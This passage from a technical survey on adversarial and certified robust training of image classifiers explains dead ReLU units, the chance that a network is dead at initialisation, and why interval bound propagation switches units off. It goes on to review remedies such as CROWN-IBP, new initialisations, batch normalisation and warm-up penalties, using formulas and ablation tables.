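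None of these papers counts dead layers during PGD training. It would be simple to pass the attacked training images through the network after each epoch, record which units activate on at least one image, and compare the timing of any deaths with the loss. A layer that died while the loss was still falling could have caused the collapse, whereas one that died after the network had stopped responding to its input would be a consequence of it.

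### Death before training begins

A network can also be dead before it has seen any data. For a fixed input, a unit with random weights is inactive with probability one half, because reversing the signs of all its weights reverses the sign of z, and both sets of weights are equally likely. All N units in a layer are inactive with probability 2^(−N). The input therefore survives a layer with probability 1 − 2^(−N), and Lu and colleagues obtain the probability that L layers of this width eliminate it:

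$$1-\big(1-2^{-N}\big)^L$$

The formula assumes symmetrically distributed weights, zero biases and a ReLU after every layer. Without a ReLU in the output layer, the exponent is L − 1. A network can output zero for one input and still respond to others, so the formula gives only an upper bound on the probability that the entire network is dead. The table compares this bound with simulations by Lu and colleagues for ten layers.

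| Width N | Bound, ReLU in every layer | Bound, no ReLU in the output layer | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 74% | 70% | over 60% |
| 5 | 27% | 25% | over 10% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.9% | about 1% |

The simulations used networks with a single input number, no biases and a ReLU in every layer, with a million random networks for each estimate. Without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number, so the outputs for +1 and −1 determine the output for every other input. The network is dead only if both outputs are zero. An image input has many more directions in which a signal might survive, so the whole network should be less likely to die.

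The bound falls quickly with width. It stays below 1% for at most ten layers of ten units each, but for more than 10,000 layers of twenty units each.

Rister and Rubin added a bound in the other direction. For a network with k layers of n units, they prove that the probability P of being alive satisfies

$$\big(1-2^{-n}\big)^k\;\le\;P\;\le\;\big(1-2^{-n^2-n}\big)^{k-1}$$

The lower bound holds because one surviving input is enough to keep a network alive. The upper bound uses the fact that ReLU outputs are never negative, so the next layer must be dead if none of its n² weights and n biases is positive.

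For ten layers of width 3, the two bounds put the probability of death between 0.2% and 74%. In simulations with 1,024 random networks of each size, the probability moved towards the upper bound as the networks grew deeper. Still, the width needed for a 99% chance of being alive grows slowly with depth. By the lower bound on that chance, the width needed is 10 for ten layers, 14 for a hundred and 17 for a thousand.

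An attacker can also cause this kind of death on purpose. According to *Let the Neurons Die* (2026), rearranging the starting weights can make units in later layers inactive with high probability.

### Starting weights that avoid death

Since a dead start comes from unlucky signs, Rister and Rubin propose flipping them. Before training, their method passes the data through the network one layer at a time. If a layer eliminates more than half of the examples that survived the earlier layers, the method reverses the signs of all that layer's weights and biases. This changes the sign of every z, so the eliminated examples come back. At least 1/2^k of the examples therefore survive k layers. For ten layers and the 60,000 MNIST training images, this guarantees only 58 survivors, but far more survived in simulations.

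In *A weight initialization based on the linear product structure for neural networks*, Chen, Hao and He (2021) redraw the weights of randomly chosen layers, favoring later layers. Repeated redrawing makes more of the weights positive. Because a hidden layer's outputs are never negative, positive weights in the next layer help keep that layer's units active.

On the same task of computing |x| with ten hidden layers of width 2, 4.5% of 1,000 runs with He (Kaiming) initialisation avoided collapse. One round of redrawing raised this to 9.5%, and the best number of rounds gave about 40%. For a two-dimensional function and a network with 20 hidden layers of width 4, eight rounds raised the share from 22.9% to 98.9%. Some of the runs that avoided collapse still fitted the function poorly. Too much redrawing is also harmful, because it makes nearly all the weights positive, and the network then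 behaves like a linear one.

Other popular initialisations help less. Lu and colleagues found that orthogonal initialisation, which starts each layer with mutually perpendicular weight vectors, reduced the probability of death only slightly.

### Whether a dead start explains collapse under attack

A network can be dead at initialisation, or adversarial training can kill one that was alive at the start. Death at initialisation happens before any attack, so it does not depend on the attack radius, and it ruins ordinary training just as surely.

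The bound for dead starts is too low to explain the collapses on MNIST. Rister and Rubin show that in a convolutional network the number of filters takes the place of the number of units in the lower bound. The w = 1 network has 2 filters, then 4 filters, then 64 hidden units, so for symmetric starting weights its probability of being dead at the start is at most

$$1-\Big(1-\tfrac14\Big)\Big(1-\tfrac1{16}\Big)\Big(1-2^{-64}\Big)\approx 30\%$$

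The same calculation gives 7% for w = 2 and 0.4% for w = 4. Yet the great majority of Ye and colleagues' runs at w = 1 collapsed. Kim and Wang's networks probably began PGD training as accurate classifiers, which have no dead layer blocking their input.

Units that are dead at initialisation could still contribute to collapse. If one of two filters is dead from the beginning, the attack has to kill only the other. One could test this by counting the dead units in many random networks of the same width, training each against PGD at the same radius, and checking whether those with more dead units collapse more often. If dead units are the cause, reviving them before training should lower the rate of collapse. If reviving them made no difference, initialisation would matter for some other reason, such as the size of the first gradients.

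### Activations, normalisation and skip connections under PGD training

A leaky ReLU gives negative values a small slope, often 0.01, instead of zero. With that slope, a unit that is negative for every example still receives a hundredth of the usual gradient and can recover in principle. Rister and Rubin suspect that such a weak gradient is often no better than none, because examples with stronger gradients dominate the average over a batch. The unit also passes on a hundredth of the perturbation, so the attack can still change its output. But a network of leaky units can still approach a constant output by shrinking its weights.

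Lu and colleagues tested SELU, whose output for negative inputs follows an exponential curve rather than being zero. With this activation, their deep, narrow networks did not collapse and fitted the target function closely. SELU's slope still approaches zero for very negative inputs, so a unit pushed far enough into that range could nearly die.

Batch normalisation also worked. It subtracts the batch average from each unit's z, so that z is above zero for some examples and below zero for others. It then rescales the result and adds a learned shift, which can still kill the unit during training if it becomes strongly negative. At initialisation, Rister and Rubin found that batch normalisation kept the network alive but did not increase the share of examples that survived.

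Two other common techniques, weight normalisation and dropout, failed in Lu and colleagues' tests. Weight normalisation only expresses the weights as a length and a direction, and dropout adds more zeros by randomly switching units off during training. All these tests used ordinary training, so they measured protection against networks that are dead from the start, not protection against an attacker.

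Sooksatra, Hamerly and Rivas (2023), in *Is ReLU Adversarially Robust?*, cap the ReLU at a maximum β, so that its output is max(0, min(z, β)). In MNIST networks trained without adversarial examples, a low cap stopped perturbations from growing from layer to layer, but a very low one made the networks underfit because the gradients vanished. They report that adversarial training made a capped network more robust than one with the usual ReLU.

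However, the cap seems a poor remedy for collapse. A capped unit has zero slope above β as well as below zero, so it can get stuck at either end. Zero slopes also remove gradients that PGD uses, which can make a network look more robust than it is.

The most suggestive result on skip connections under PGD is still Ye and colleagues' comparison of the narrowest ResNet and LeNet, though the two networks also differ in depth and normalisation. Liu and colleagues report that their ResNet-18 was more robust than their VGG network despite having fewer weights, but they trained the two with different optimisers, and neither collapsed.

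PGD training also failed for the ResNet-18 on MNIST at a radius of 0.4 and for the Wide ResNet on random labels, so skip connections are clearly not enough to prevent failure. A single dead layer bypassed by a skip connection could not have made either network's output constant. The plateau fits these failures better. This suggests that adversarial training can stall without any dead layer, and that in a narrow network a dead layer may then make the stall permanent.

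Separating the effects of these protections would require testing a leaky ReLU, batch normalisation and a bypass around each layer one at a time in a network that reliably collapses, such as the w = 1 LeNet at a radius of 0.3. Researchers have run more direct tests of this kind on batch normalisation and an activation called ParamRamp in certified training, because interval bounds push units towards inactivity even more strongly.

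## How training on interval bounds switches units off

In some networks produced by certified training, about nine in ten hidden units output zero for a given image, however an attacker changes it within the perturbation radius. Training switches these units off because interval bound propagation gives its tightest bounds for units that output zero across the whole radius.

### The interval rules

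IBP begins with the interval from x − ε to x + ε for every pixel. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, carry each interval through a layer of weighted sums as a midpoint μ and a half-width r:

$$\mu' = W\mu + b,\qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

Here W contains the layer's weights, b contains its biases, and |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The value z of each unit lies between l = μ′ − r′ and u = μ′ + r′. A ReLU turns the interval [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)], and both rules apply again at the next layer.

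At the end, every logit has a lower and an upper limit. The loss uses the worst combination of them, with the lower limit for the true class y and the upper limit for every other class:

$$\hat z_k=\begin{cases}\underline z_k & \text{if } k=y\\ \overline z_k & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If the true class has the interval [1, 3] and its closest rival has [0, 2], the worst-case logits are 1 and 2, and the method cannot verify the image. There may be no single altered image that produces both values.

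Gowal and colleagues train on a mixture of the ordinary loss and the loss at these worst-case logits, called the interval loss below:

$$\kappa\,L(z,y)+(1-\kappa)\,L(\hat z,y)$$

Training lowers κ from 1 to either 0.5 or 0 while raising the radius from zero. Computing the bounds takes only about two extra passes through the network, much less computation than a PGD attack with many steps.

IBP is cheap because it forgets how units depend on each other. Suppose x lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and a network computes

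$$\mathrm{relu}(x+2)-\mathrm{relu}(x+1)$$

Both units are active throughout this range, so the result is always (x + 2) − (x + 1) = 1. IBP finds that the first unit lies in [1.5, 2.5] and the second in [0.5, 1.5]. It then computes a lower bound of 1.5 − 1.5 = 0 and an upper bound of 2.5 − 0.5 = 2. The lower bound would require x to be −0.5 in the first unit and 0.5 in the second.

If the biases change from 2 and 1 to −2 and −1, both units are inactive over the whole range and output exactly zero, so the interval for their difference has zero width. Adding an output bias of 1 restores the original function, now with the exact bound [1, 1]. Nothing is lost here because the function was already constant. In a classifier, switching units off tightens the bound in the same way but can also remove information about the class.

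### Why unstable units are pushed down

Training on interval bounds favours inactive units more strongly than this example suggests. Take a single unit relu(x + b) over the same range of x. For any bias b of 0.5 or more, the unit is active and its output interval has a width of 1. At b = 0 the unit is unstable and its interval is [0, 0.5]. At b = −0.5 or below it is inactive and the width is zero. Lowering the bias therefore narrows the interval only while the unit is unstable, and keeps narrowing it until the unit is off.

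If a unit in any layer is unstable on an image, slightly raising its bias cannot lower the interval loss on that image. The lower limit of the unit's output stays at zero and the upper limit rises, so the new interval contains the old one, and interval arithmetic never produces a tighter result from a wider interval. From the second hidden layer onwards, slightly raising one of the unit's incoming weights cannot lower the loss either, because the outputs it multiplies are never negative.

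When a unit is unstable on an image, the interval loss on that image can therefore push the unit down but never up. Only images on which the unit is already active, or the ordinary loss on unaltered images that switch it on, can push it up. This argument applies only to networks without batch normalisation.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, explain the preference by the error that IBP introduces at each ReLU. IBP introduces no error at an inactive unit, because the output is exactly zero. For an active unit, it keeps the range of the output but discards its exact dependence on the input, which widens the bound later on, as the first example shows.

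Shi and colleagues' comparison with CROWN-IBP supports this explanation. Early in training, CROWN-IBP mixes in a second bound that replaces each ReLU with linear limits. This bound is exact for active units as well as inactive ones. Networks trained this way had about 19% active units without any special measures, more than Shi and colleagues' improved version of IBP in the same setting, even though CROWN-IBP finishes training on plain interval bounds.

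### Why bounds explode at initialisation

Units are unstable when their intervals are wide, and the intervals are very wide in a newly initialised network. Shi and colleagues calculate how much the intervals widen from layer to layer. Let Δ be the width of a unit's interval before the ReLU and δ the width after it. The rule for half-widths gives Δ = |W|δ, with δ from the previous layer. If each unit has n inputs, the average Δ is therefore n · E|W| times the average δ, where E|W| is the average absolute weight.

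The ReLU then halves the average width. With random weights that are equally likely to be positive or negative, an interval and its mirror image are equally likely. The interval [−1, 3] becomes [0, 3], with a width of 3, and its mirror image [−3, 1] becomes [0, 1], with a width of 1. Their average is 2, half the original width of 4. The same is true of any such pair, so the growth per layer is

$$\frac{E(\Delta_i)}{E(\Delta_{i-1})}=\frac n2\,E|W|$$

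With the initialisation that Shi and colleagues call Xavier, the default in earlier work on certified training, each layer multiplies the width of the interval bounds by √n/4, where n is the number of inputs per unit. This value corresponds to weights drawn uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n, whose average absolute value is 1/(2√n). A layer with 256 inputs per unit multiplies the width by 4, and five such layers multiply it by about 1,000.

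Shi and colleagues also measured the growth in a seven-layer convolutional network, averaging over 100 random draws of the weights.

| Inputs per unit | Xavier (uniform) | Kaiming (uniform) |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 1.30 | 3.20 |
| 576 | 6.00 | 14.70 |
| 1,152 | 8.48 | 20.77 |
| 32,768 | 45.25 | 110.85 |

The last row is the fully connected layer. Multiplying the Xavier values for all six hidden layers of this network gives a growth factor of about 150,000.

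The larger weights of Kaiming initialisation make the intervals grow faster, which leads to a higher verified error even when training succeeds. After 160 epochs of plain IBP training on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, the verified error was 68.07% with Kaiming initialisation and 67.01% with Xavier.

Intervals grow faster in wider networks because n, the number of inputs per unit, increases with the width. In the MNIST networks that Ye and colleagues trained against PGD, every layer after the first has w times as many inputs per unit as at w = 1. If the weights follow the Xavier rule above and the filters are 5 by 5, the intervals grow about 15-fold between the input and the logits at w = 1, and about 1,000-fold at w = 16. Only the narrow network collapsed in PGD training, but it starts with much tighter interval bounds than the wide one.

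Gowal and colleagues write that IBP uses up a large part of a network's capacity, so larger models often do better, but the intermediate bounds can explode in larger models. They give this as the main reason for raising the radius gradually.

### How many units are inactive after training

Shi and colleagues trained their seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, then counted the units in each state. The unstable share in the table is 100% minus the other two shares.

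| Network | Inactive | Active | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without batch normalisation | 90.57% | 7.37% | 2.06% |
| With batch normalisation | 75.90% | 21.30% | 2.80% |

The second network's errors match those of the paper's complete method, which includes a new initialisation and a penalty on unbalanced unit states. The first network therefore probably had both too. If so, 90.57% of its units were inactive despite two measures against inactivity. The paper also reports that a shorter warm-up leaves more units inactive, but shows this only in a graph.

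In *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Lyu, Guo and colleagues (2021) examined the largest of Gowal and colleagues' architectures after IBP training on CIFAR-10. On average over 100 test images, most of its units were "dead", meaning that their upper limit for the image was zero or less. In a normally trained network, more than 95% of the units were unstable.

They also found indirect evidence for this by comparing interval bounds with linear bounds. Linear bounds are several orders of magnitude tighter on a normally trained network because they handle unstable units better, but on an IBP-trained network they raised the average lower bound on the margin between the true class and the others only from 2.125 to 2.152. The small gain makes sense if few units are unstable and most are inactive, since both methods give the same bound for an inactive unit.

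In *CTBENCH*, a benchmark that retrains the leading certified methods under equal conditions, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) confirm that few unstable units remain. They fed 50 randomly altered copies of each image through networks trained at 2/255 on CIFAR-10 and recorded which units switched on or off. This gives a minimum for the share of unstable units, and interval bounds give a maximum. With IBP training, the minimum was 0.97% and the maximum was 1.26%, so the interval bounds are close to the true share.

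Lyu and colleagues use "dead" to mean inactive on a given image, and a unit that is inactive on one image may be active on others. If each of ten classes used a separate tenth of the units, 90% of the units would be inactive on any given image, even though every unit would be active for one of the classes. The published shares are averages over images, so they do not show how many units are inactive on every image.

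Lyu and colleagues point out that a unit passes no gradient from either part of the training loss on an image where it is inactive, because its z is zero or less at both limits and on the unaltered image. Raising the radius can lift the upper limit above zero again and restore a gradient. But the unit is then unstable on that image, so the interval loss can only push it back down.

This may explain why a short warm-up leaves more units off. While the radius is small, the ordinary loss has the most influence on training, and some units become active by a wide margin on the images they respond to. These units stay active as the intervals widen, and the interval loss can then raise their activations as well as lower them. When the radius increases faster, more units become unstable before they have built up that margin.

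### From wide bounds to a constant output

Gowal and colleagues report that on MNIST at a radius of 0.4, no model trained without gradually increasing the radius exceeded 11.35% accuracy, which is what a model gets by labelling every test image a one. Their models came in three sizes, the largest with 17 million weights in its CIFAR-10 version, so collapse in certified training is not confined to narrow networks.

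The measurements and the interval rules suggest the following course of events:

1. The intervals are very wide at the start. Shi and colleagues measured this in untrained networks.
2. Almost all units are therefore unstable. Shi and colleagues observed this too, and saw most units become either active or inactive as training went on.
3. The interval loss is far above that of a constant output. This is a calculation. At a radius of 0.4 each pixel's interval has a width of 0.8, and a 1,000-fold growth turns this into about 800 at the logits. The worst-case logit of the true class is then about 800 below the others, which gives a loss of around 800, compared with 2.30 for a constant output.
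4. Training lowers the biases and weights of the unstable units. The direction follows from the interval rules, but how far the units move before they learn anything useful is an inference.
5. All the units in some layer become inactive on every training image, which leaves a dead layer. This is an inference as well, because the reported accuracy of the failed runs does not show the state of their units.

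The weights could also shrink until the output hardly varies. This would narrow every interval without switching any unit off, and would produce the same 11.35%. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019), which introduced CROWN-IBP, reports something similar in training on linear bounds alone. The radius rose from 0 to 0.3 over 60 epochs in a small MNIST network. The norm of the second layer's weights did not grow, and began to fall at a radius of about 0.2, while the verified error started to climb.

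Under CROWN-IBP, the same norm kept growing throughout training. This growth and the high share of inactive units in networks trained on interval bounds suggest that such networks tighten their bounds mainly by switching units off. But all of these networks trained successfully, so the explanation may not apply to the ones that collapsed.

The networks that gave constant outputs in Gowal and colleagues' failed runs could almost certainly have done better. When the radius increased gradually, the median verified error at the same radius was about 25% for the small network and 16% for the large one, whereas a classifier that always answers "one" has a verified error of 88.65%. The failed and successful runs differed in their schedule, so the failure came from how the networks were trained.

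The margin is smaller on harder tasks. The IBP network in Mao and colleagues' benchmark had a certified accuracy (100% minus the verified error) of 35.28% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 10% for a constant output. A constant output can also have a lower interval loss than a network whose true worst-case loss is lower. Such a network may classify every permitted input correctly and still have bounds so wide that its interval loss exceeds the 2.30 of a constant classifier, whose bounds are exact.

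### Divergence and variation between runs

Papers on IBP differ on how stable it is because their training procedures differ. Zhang and colleagues write that using only IBP "frequently leads to divergence", and that the loose bounds early in training make the method unstable and hard to tune. Gowal and colleagues call their training stable because ten independent runs of their large MNIST network gave consistent results. Those runs began with the ordinary loss and increased the radius gradually.

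Even with these precautions, the small network's results varied considerably between runs. The table gives the verified error of Gowal and colleagues' networks on MNIST at a radius of 0.4, over ten runs of each.

| Network | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 23.10% | 24.94% | 26.63% |
| Medium | 17.61% | 18.02% | 18.11% |
| Large | 16.00% | 16.33% | 16.74% |

The middle half of the runs spans 3.5 points for the small network and less than one point for the other two. This may be because losing a few more units matters more in a network that has few, although the small network is also shallower.

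Shi and colleagues write that both IBP and CROWN-IBP can easily diverge or get stuck at a degenerate solution without a long warm-up. They cite an earlier CIFAR-10 network that was trained for 2,000 epochs, 900 of them warm-up.

Once training gets past the early phase, the results vary little between runs. In Shi and colleagues' five runs of plain IBP on MNIST at 0.4, with batch normalisation in every layer, the mean verified error was 12.03%, with a standard deviation of 0.09 points. A ResNeXt, a deeper design with residual connections, varied about ten times as much, with a mean of 15.36% and a standard deviation of 0.94 points. CROWN-IBP was not consistently steadier than IBP, with standard deviations of 0.22 points for the first network and 0.78 for the ResNeXt.

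### How much inactivity is too much

Some inactive units are useful because they block perturbations, as Lyu and colleagues acknowledge. But they object that too many limit what the network can compute, because most of the values in its hidden layers are then zero. Shi and colleagues' results are consistent with this concern. Their network with 90.57% inactive units had a verified error of 69.91%, while the one with 75.90% inactive units had a verified error of 65.58%. However, the second network also used batch normalisation, which helps ordinary training too, so the extra active units may not explain its lower error.

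The most recent comparison is by Mao and colleagues (conference version 2025). They measured utilisation, the share of units that an unaltered image switches on. In ordinary training on MNIST this was only 42.99%, so it is normal for a unit to be off for a particular image. But after ordinary training, unlike training on interval bounds, a small perturbation can often switch that unit on.

They compared IBP with two newer methods that relax the interval loss. TAPS uses interval bounds for the first part of the network and a PGD attack for the rest. MTL-IBP trains on a weighted average of the PGD loss and the interval loss. All networks used batch normalisation, a gradual warm-up, and the initialisation and penalty from Shi and colleagues. The table gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, on MNIST in percent.

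| Method | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 98.87 / 98.26 | 98.54 / 93.80 |
| TAPS | 99.16 / 98.52 | 98.56 / 93.95 |
| MTL-IBP | 99.18 / 98.37 | 98.74 / 93.90 |

At a radius of 0.1, TAPS and MTL-IBP switched off more units than IBP but were still more accurate. The gain in certified accuracy is small. It is clearly larger than the variation between runs for TAPS, but only about the same size for MTL-IBP. A network with fewer active units is therefore not necessarily worse.

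The networks also differed in how strongly training penalised large weights, which could affect how many units switch off. The penalty was five times as strong for MTL-IBP as for IBP, but only half as strong for TAPS. It therefore cannot be the reason that both methods had fewer active units.

At a radius of 0.3, the order was reversed, with TAPS and MTL-IBP keeping more units active than IBP. Mao and colleagues conclude that the ability to keep as many units active as the task needs may be what matters. EDAC, a refined form of adversarial training, showed the same pattern of utilisation as TAPS and MTL-IBP, and it was more robust than ordinary PGD training at a radius of 0.3.

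The percentage of inactive units that becomes harmful depends on the radius and the dataset. At a small radius on an easy dataset, a few well-chosen units are enough to separate the digits. A larger radius seems to require more active units, perhaps because each feature becomes less reliable under attack, but it also widens the intervals, which increases the pressure to switch units off.

A related measurement by Mao and colleagues leads to a similar conclusion. They estimated how close each network's interval bounds were to the best possible ones, as a sign of how strongly training had constrained the weights. At small radii, the networks with the loosest bounds had the highest certified accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10. At large radii, the relationship was much less clear, and loosening the constraint in the wrong way could reduce certified accuracy.

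On CIFAR-10, none of the certified methods kept more units active at the larger radius, although adversarial training did. Current certified methods therefore still lose units at the radii where the networks seem to need them most. Mao and colleagues suggest working on a better warm-up.

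## Remedies for collapse in interval bound training

Collapse in interval bound training begins early, because the bounds of an untrained network are far too wide and switching units off easily narrows them. Some remedies keep the bounds narrow until the network has learned to distinguish the classes. Others push inactive units to become active again, or give units another way to resist perturbations.

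### Growing the radius and keeping the ordinary loss

Gowal and colleagues change both the radius and κ, the weight of the ordinary loss in their mixture with the interval loss, as training goes on. After a short period of ordinary training, a ramp of T steps begins. At step t of the ramp,

$$\epsilon(t)=\epsilon_{\text{train}}\frac tT,\qquad \kappa(t)=1-(1-\kappa_{\text{final}})\frac tT$$

They tried final values of 0 and 0.5 for κ and kept the better result. On MNIST, the first 2,000 of 60,000 steps are ordinary training, and the perturbation radius increases over the next 10,000. On CIFAR-10, the first 5,000 of 100,000 steps are ordinary training, and the radius increases over the next 50,000, so it reaches its full value only after 1,760 of the 3,200 epochs.

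The radius schedule addresses the wide bounds by increasing the radius gradually from zero, where every interval is a single point and the interval loss equals the ordinary loss. The weights can then adapt while the intervals are still narrow. The κ schedule counters the one-sided pressure on unstable units by including the ordinary loss, which can also push them up. The radius schedule matters more, since the MNIST networks failed to learn without it.

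A third change tightens the bounds at the last layer by subtracting a rival class's weights from the true class's before computing the interval. Suppose the true class has the logit 2a and its rival has the logit a, where a lies between 1 and 3. Separate intervals for the two logits are [2, 6] and [1, 3], so the worst case puts the rival ahead by 1. Subtracting the weights first gives a difference of a, which is never below 1. This change helped the small MNIST network most. Its median verified error at a radius of 0.4 fell from 25.67% to 24.94%, while the large network's fell only from 16.39% to 16.33%.

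An epoch on the small MNIST network took 3.5 seconds, compared with 8.5 seconds for seven-step PGD training and two minutes for an earlier method based on linear bounds.

### Tighter bounds at the start: CROWN-IBP

CROWN-IBP replaces the loose early bounds with tighter ones. For an unstable unit whose z lies between l and u, Zhang and colleagues enclose the ReLU between two straight lines:

$$\alpha z\;\le\;\max(0,z)\;\le\;\frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}$$

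The slope α is 1 if u is larger than |l| and 0 otherwise. With l = −1 and u = 3, the upper line is ¾(z + 1). At z = 0 this line limits the output to 0.75, whereas the interval rule allows any value up to 3. Because the limits depend on z, errors that cancel between units can also cancel in the bound.

Computing such lines for every layer takes too long for large networks. CROWN-IBP therefore uses plain intervals to find l and u in the hidden layers and applies the lines only once, in a backward pass from the output. This pass takes about as much computation as one ordinary pass for each class.

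Let m_IBP and m_CROWN be the lower bounds on the true class's lead over each other class, from intervals and from lines. The loss is

$$\kappa L(z,y)+(1-\kappa)\,L\big(-[(1-\beta)\,m_{\text{IBP}}+\beta\, m_{\text{CROWN}}],\,y\big)$$

where β falls linearly from 1 to 0 while the radius grows. Any weighted average of two valid lower bounds is itself a valid lower bound, so the loss remains an upper bound on the worst case throughout.

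Training switches from linear bounds to interval bounds because linear bounds restrict the weights too much at a large perturbation radius. This problem is small at 2/255 on CIFAR-10, so Zhang and colleagues kept β at 1, and so kept the linear bounds, throughout training there. The verified error was 46.03%, compared with 55.19% for their best IBP run.

The lines can also be looser than intervals. In the example above, the lower line gives −1 at z = −1, although a ReLU never outputs less than zero. Lyu and colleagues measured the effect on a CIFAR-10 network trained with IBP. Its verified error was 70.10% with intervals and 85.66% with CROWN-IBP's usual lines, but 70.01% with lines chosen to be at least as tight as the intervals.

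The table compares the two training methods on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using Gowal and colleagues' largest architecture. Each cell gives the percent error on unchanged images, then the percent verified error.

| κ during training | IBP | CROWN-IBP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 throughout | 59.41 / 71.22 | 54.02 / 66.94 |
| From 1 to 0 | 58.43 / 70.81 | 55.27 / 67.76 |
| From 1 to 0.5 | 49.01 / 72.68 | 45.47 / 69.55 |

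CROWN-IBP has the lower error in every row. Keeping half of the ordinary loss until the end of training makes the network about 9 points more accurate on unchanged images but raises the verified error by about 2 or 3 points.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the ramp length across a range of small and medium-sized architectures. With a short ramp and κ at 0 throughout, IBP did not converge reliably on all of them. The ordinary loss therefore helps to stabilise training, although a network can train without it when the ramp is long.

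Warm-up remained long even with tighter bounds. Shi and colleagues cite a network that used 900 of its 2,000 training epochs for warm-up and was trained with a later version of CROWN-IBP with loss fusion. Loss fusion bounds the final loss directly instead of the margin over each class, which avoids computation that grows with the number of classes.

### Starting weights that keep interval widths constant

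Shi and colleagues asked why the warm-up had to be so long, and they traced part of the answer to the starting weights. In a layer with n inputs per unit, the average interval width grows by a factor of (n/2)·E|W|. For weights drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the average absolute weight E|W| is σ√(2/π). Setting the growth factor to 1 gives

$$\frac n2\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac2\pi}=1\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \sigma=\frac{\sqrt{2\pi}}{n}$$

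The measured growth was between 1.00 and 1.01 in layers with 27 to 32,768 inputs per unit. A residual connection adds the interval widths of two layers, which doubles the total. The correction is to halve the weights that follow the connection.

These weights are very small. With 1,152 inputs per unit, σ is 0.0022, about a nineteenth of its value in Kaiming initialisation. Kaiming's larger weights keep the ordinary signal at a steady size from layer to layer, so with the smaller weights the differences between images also shrink. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that this can hurt early in the warm-up, when training is still close to ordinary training.

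Batch normalisation restores the size of the signal, but it widens the intervals again by the same factor. In a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network with batch normalisation throughout, the logarithm of the total widening was 11.56 in the first epoch with the new initialisation and 16.29 without it. The derivation, which leaves out batch normalisation, would give 0. A few epochs later the values were 11.24 and 11.90, so the new initialisation had lost most of its advantage.

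### Batch normalisation in every layer

Earlier certified networks used batch normalisation in some layers or none. Shi and colleagues put it after every convolutional and fully connected layer except the last. For each unit it computes the mean μ and the standard deviation s over the unaltered images in a batch, then transforms both limits of the interval in the same way:

$$l'=a\,\frac{l-\mu}{s}+b,\qquad u'=a\,\frac{u-\mu}{s}+b$$

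Here a and b are learned, and a is positive (a negative a would swap the limits). Subtracting μ centres the intervals around zero across the batch and cancels the unit's original bias. Lowering that bias by 1 lowers l, u and μ by 1 each, so l′ and u′ don't change. Training therefore can't switch a unit off by lowering its original bias, which would be the simplest way, but it can still lower b.

Shi and colleagues tested the two operations separately on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Subtracting the mean raised the share of active units from 7.37% to 13.48% and lowered the verified error from 69.91% to 68.07%. Dividing by the standard deviation did slightly better, with 16.94% of units active and a verified error of 67.78%, but neither operation alone matched the two together.

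Centring therefore explains only part of the benefit. Shi and colleagues suspect that rescaling makes the network easier to train in general, so there is less to gain from switching units off.

### Two penalties during the warm-up

The third change adds two penalties to the loss while the radius grows. One penalises wide intervals. Let Δ̄₀ be the average interval width at the input, Δ̄ᵢ the average width in layer i before the ReLU, and m the number of hidden layers:

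$$\mathcal L_{\text{width}}=\frac1{\tau m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\Big(0,\;\tau-\frac{\bar\Delta_0}{\bar\Delta_i}\Big)$$

With the tolerance τ at 0.5, a layer incurs no penalty until its intervals are more than twice as wide as those at the input. If they are 1,000 times as wide, the ratio of input width to layer width is close to zero and narrowing the layer's intervals a little hardly changes it, so the penalty's gradient is weak. This may be why the penalty worked better when training also began with the new weights.

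The other penalty balances active and inactive units. For each unit j in a layer, let cⱼ be the midpoint of its interval before the ReLU, and let c̄ be the average midpoint in that layer. Shi and colleagues compare how much the two groups contribute to the layer's mean and to its variance:

$$A_i=\frac{\sum_{\text{active}}c_j}{-\sum_{\text{inactive}}c_j},\qquad V_i=\frac{\sum_{\text{active}}(c_j-\bar c)^2}{\sum_{\text{inactive}}(c_j-\bar c)^2}$$

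$$\mathcal L_{\text{balance}}=\frac1{\tau m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big[\max\big(0,\tau-\min(A_i,\tfrac1{A_i})\big)+\max\big(0,\tau-\min(V_i,\tfrac1{V_i})\big)\Big]$$

The mean alone could miss an imbalance. If nine inactive units have midpoints of −1 and one active unit has a midpoint of 9, A is 1, but V is 81/9 = 9, far outside the tolerated range of 0.5 to 2.

This penalty uses pre-ReLU values, so its gradient reaches the weights of inactive units, which get no gradient from either part of the ordinary training loss. The penalty can therefore reactivate these units. It cannot do so in a layer where every unit is inactive, because Shi and colleagues apply it only to layers with at least one active and one inactive unit.

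The sum of the penalties is multiplied by λ₀(1 − ε/ε_target), which reaches zero when the radius ε reaches its target. On CIFAR-10, the mean verified error stayed between 65.42% and 66.91% for values of λ₀ between 0.1 and 2, so λ₀ does not need fine tuning. The radius grows exponentially during the first quarter of the ramp and linearly afterwards, which keeps it small for longer at the beginning.

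### What each change contributed

The ablation on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 shows how the changes depend on each other. The table gives the mean verified error over five runs, in percent. Both schedules began with one epoch of ordinary training, then increased the radius over 20 epochs in the shorter schedule and 80 in the longer one.

| Batch normalisation | New initialisation | Penalties | 70 epochs | 160 epochs |
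|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | None | 70.18 | 69.43 |
| Convolutional layers only | No | None | 71.12 | 69.21 |
| Every hidden layer | No | None | 69.88 | 67.01 |
| Every hidden layer | Yes | None | 69.60 | 67.63 |
| Every hidden layer | Yes | Width | 68.96 | 66.74 |
| Every hidden layer | Yes | Balance | 69.38 | 66.46 |
| Every hidden layer | No | Both | 69.29 | 66.34 |
| Every hidden layer | Yes | Both | 68.81 | 65.58 |

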